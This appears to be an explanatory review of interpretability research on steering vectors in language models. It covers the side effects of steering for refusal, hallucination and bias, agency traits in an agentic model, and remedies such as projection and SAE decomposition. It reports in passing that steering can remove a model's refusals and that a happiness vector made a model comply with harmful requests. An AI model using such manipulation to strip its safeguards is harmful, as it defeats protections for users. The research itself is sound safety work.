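If one score rises by 3 points and another falls by 4, $E$ is $\sqrt{(9 + 16)/2}$, or about 3.5 points. Siu and colleagues call this "entanglement", but it measures side effects on behaviour, not the angle between two directions. Because the changes are squared, $E$ also doesn't show whether a score rose or fell, which the cosine is supposed to predict.

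These are the average side effects in percentage points:

| Behaviour affected | Removing refusal | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Honesty and factual accuracy | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Harmful changes made up about 84% of the total change, measured in squared points. However, removing refusal mostly improved honesty and factual accuracy scores.

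The averages don't show how much side effects differed between models. Testing only Llama, Qwen or Gemma would have led to wrong conclusions about the others. Removing refusal severely damaged Llama's moral judgement but hardly affected Qwen's. Steering against one kind of hallucination moved Gemma's political answers to the left and Llama's to the right.

Siu and colleagues steered the models towards better answers to short moral dilemmas, which improved Llama's score by up to 21.2% but barely changed Qwen's. With two of the five methods, however, Llama also became more biased, stereotyping more and agreeing more with toxic statements about demographic groups. It also invented more facts, although it contradicted the text in its prompt less often. The steering direction may represent something narrow that separates right from wrong answers to those dilemmas, since a direction for goodness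 in general should have reduced bias.

Steering emotions can have moral side effects too. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Zou and colleagues in which a happiness vector made a model comply with harmful requests. One possible reason is that cheerful texts also tend to be agreeable, so the vector included a willingness to go along with the user. The paper also cites work by Durmus and colleagues in which steering along a feature for awareness of gender bias increased age bias.

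Two vectors with the same target can have opposite side effects. When Siu and colleagues steered Llama to invent fewer facts, one method also made it contradict its prompt less often, while another made it contradict the prompt more often. A single cosine between the two concepts can't predict both results, so a prediction has to use the particular vector and layer.

The study tested only short replies, of at most 64 tokens, and gave the models no chance to reason first. The social behaviours were scored by an AI judge whose agreement with people averaged a kappa of 0.71 in earlier work. Each of those datasets has about 110 prompts, so a single changed reply moves the score by 0.9 points. Because $E$ squares the changes, random ones add up instead of cancelling out. None of the five methods steers along a random direction, so it is unclear how much of the spillover any push of the same size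 would have caused.

Siu and colleagues suggest superposition as an explanation, but only as a hypothesis that their experiments don't test.

### Five traits that steered as one

*Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (Yap, 2026) compared the directions for five traits of Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B acting as an agent: autonomy, eagerness to use tools, persistence, attitude to risk, and deference. For each trait, Yap trained a probe on SAE features, then used the SAE's dictionary to turn the probe's weights into a steering vector.

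The model worked through 50 scenarios in which it could run code, search the web, read and write files, or ask the user for help. Without steering, 78% of its tool calls were requests for help. Steering towards autonomy at twice the base strength cut these requests from 1.04 to 0.12 per scenario and raised calls to the other tools from 0.30 to 2.10.

The vectors were nearly perpendicular, with no cosine above 0.086. The simple prediction is that side effects should be less than a tenth as large as the intended effect. They were often larger. This table gives the change in three of the scores, in standard deviations:

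| Steering vector | Autonomy | Tool use | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Tool use | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Deference | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Persistence | 1.29 | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Attitude to risk | 1.29 | 0.26 | 0.40 |

Yap concludes that the five traits share a single "agency axis" in behaviour, running from asking the user to acting alone. Several perpendicular directions could affect whether a model asks or acts, much as geometrically different refusal directions produced similar refusal rates in an earlier experiment.

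This is a serious problem for the cosine prediction, but the evidence is weaker than it appears in the table. Most of the vectors come from different layers, so the cosines between them mean little. The only pair from the same layer is tool use and attitude to risk, with a cosine of −0.065. Based on that cosine, steering towards tool use should have lowered the risk score slightly, but the score rose by 0.45.

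The scores are also crude. A run counts as autonomous if the model never asks the user for help, even if it does nothing. The vectors for persistence and risk mostly stopped the model from using tools, so their high autonomy scores probably reflect inactivity. The deference score is the reverse of the autonomy score, so a model that follows its instructions exactly without asking anything scores low on deference. This could explain why steering towards deference seemed to make the model less deferential.

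The autonomy and tool-use vectors both made the model act, but they led it to use different tools. With the autonomy vector, 48% of its tool calls ran code, compared with none before steering. With the tool-use vector at three times the base strength, 88% of its tool calls were web searches.

### A trait that a probe can read but steering can't change

Yap's probes predicted attitude to risk and eagerness to use tools about equally well, explaining 79.5% and 79.2% of the variation in the labels. Both probes came from the same SAE and layer. The tool-use vector made the model use more tools, while the risk vector mostly suppressed requests for help without replacing them with other actions. The risk score rose by 0.40 at one steering strength, but the increase did not meet the study's threshold for statistical significance.

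Yap infers that the risk direction accompanies cautious or bold behaviour without causing it. Another possible explanation is that a probe's weights needn't make a good steering vector, as Yao and colleagues point out. Yap didn't try a difference in means, so a different vector for risk might have worked.

A vector's effect also depends on when and where researchers apply it. Yap's autonomy vector worked when added only while the model was reading the prompt, but had no significant effect when added only while the model was writing. Its cosine with every other direction was the same in both cases, so we can't predict from cosine alone whether a vector will have any effect.

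### What predicts whether steering works

Other geometric measures do predict whether steering will have its intended effect. Braun tested steering vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama 2-7B, using multiple-choice questions. Overall, steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, though the share ranged from 3% to 50% between behaviours.

One useful predictor is how closely the activation differences from individual training pairs align. Each pair gives a difference between two activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Suppose two pairs give (3, 4) and (3, −4). Both differences have length 5, but their second components cancel, so the average is (3, 0), which is shorter and has a cosine of only 0.6 with each of them. In Braun's data, the typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the behaviours that were easiest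 to steer and more than four times as long for the hardest.

The other predictor is how well the vector separates the two groups of training activations:

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

Here $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the groups' average scores along the vector, and $\sigma_+^2$ and $\sigma_-^2$ are their variances. Greater agreement and a higher $d'$ were each associated with larger steering effects and fewer answers that moved the wrong way.

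Increasing the agreement between individual differences didn't make steering more reliable. Braun added instructions and worked examples to the training prompts, which made the differences much more alike. With some of these prompts, a steering vector from ten pairs was almost the same as one from 500. Yet no type of prompt steered consistently better than the others, and between 29% and 43% of answers still moved the wrong way. Agreement probably reflects how the model represents a behaviour, which better prompts can't change.

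Braun didn't measure side effects, and high agreement among the differences doesn't rule them out. If every manipulative letter in the training set is shorter than its persuasive counterpart, every difference will include brevity. The differences will then agree closely, but steering against manipulation will also make letters longer.

### The missing test

None of the studies covered here correlates cosine similarity with side effects across many pairs of concepts, and results from individual cases are mixed. Sincere and sycophantic agreement had nearly perpendicular directions in the later layers of Qwen3-30B, and steering was fairly selective. Yap's five traits also had nearly perpendicular directions, but steering was not selective. In Buchan's experiment, one vector overlapped almost equally with two kinds of agreement but reduced one far more than the other.

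Steering one concept can therefore affect the other even when their cosine is low, and we can't infer the size of the side effect from a high cosine. Cosine may still predict side effects on average, particularly for small steps, where later layers are closer to linear.

Siu and colleagues have already collected much of the data needed to test whether overlap predicts side effects, including 990 changes in scores for behaviours that steering wasn't meant to affect. Researchers could build a direction for each of those behaviours at the steered layer, calculate its cosine with the steering vector, and check whether the cosine predicts the size and sign of each change. Steering with random vectors of the same length would show how much change to expect without any overlap.

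### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to choose better contrast texts. In the toy model, steering away from manipulation lowers the persuasion score by 0.96 per unit step when the contrast is neutral text, but raises it by 0.14 when the contrast is persuasive text. With persuasive text, the manipulation score also changes by only 0.14 per unit step, so this remedy needs longer steps too.

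Most of the effort goes into writing and labelling matched letters. Researchers also need more letters when the two sides use similar words, because the directions then take more data to estimate reliably.

Projection works without matched pairs, but it needs good estimates of both directions. In the toy model, it gives almost the same direction as the persuasive contrast (cosine 0.99). Its main weakness is that it protects only the concepts researchers think of, and few people would have thought to protect a model against bias while steering it towards morality. Each extra protected concept can also shorten the remaining vector.

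Projecting an unwanted component out of a vector can change a real model's behaviour. Hiramatsu and colleagues did this with a vector for unsafe text, testing two layers in each model. It clearly changed the vector's effect at the earlier layer but made little difference at the later one.

To find such components, they trained a small SAE on the differences between activations instead of on the activations themselves. They matched each activation from one set of texts with the most similar activation from the other set, then subtracted the match. The SAE learned to rebuild these differences from 16 directions, using about four at a time. To label a direction, they steered the model along it and had GPT-5.4 describe how the replies changed.

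This splits a mixed vector into parts that researchers can keep or remove. One model's vector for unsafe text contained separate directions for manipulative relationships and for propaganda. The safe texts weren't examples of honest persuasion, though, so the result doesn't show that the model separates persuasion from manipulation.

Hiramatsu and colleagues then checked whether each direction had a consistent effect. An AI judge named the main concept that steering added to each of 128 replies, and the researchers measured how similar these concepts were. In seven of eight settings, the separate directions were more consistent on average than the original vector. In the eighth, the original vector was already almost entirely about cyberattacks. Part of the improvement came from filtering out unclear or irrelevant directions, which left only two to seven of the 16. The method also needs thousands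 of examples and several AI judges. The researchers claim only that the directions affect the text differently, not that they are perpendicular.

An ordinary SAE can also clean up, or "denoise", a vector by keeping only its most important features. This looks feasible for Yap's autonomy vector, since 48 of the 16,384 features account for half of its squared length. But Yap built all five vectors from SAE features, and they still had large side effects. Without a comparison to vectors computed as plain differences in means, we can't tell whether the SAE helped.

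Developers can also limit side effects without changing the vector's direction. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any setting that changed a model's responses to ordinary instructions too much. Without this check, steering against refusal and hallucination worked better, but side effects often more than doubled. *Conditional steering* applies the vector only when a prompt resembles the ones it was made for. For refusal, this kept the stronger effect and reduced side effects to about the level with the check. It worked poorly for bias because the relevant prompts looked too much like ordinary ones, so steering switched on when it shouldn't have.

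Requests for honest and manipulative fundraising letters would probably cause the same problem, since they can be almost identical. Matched contrast texts therefore seem like the charity's best starting point. It would still need to check whether the steered letters were less persuasive, and whether accuracy or bias had changed unexpectedly.
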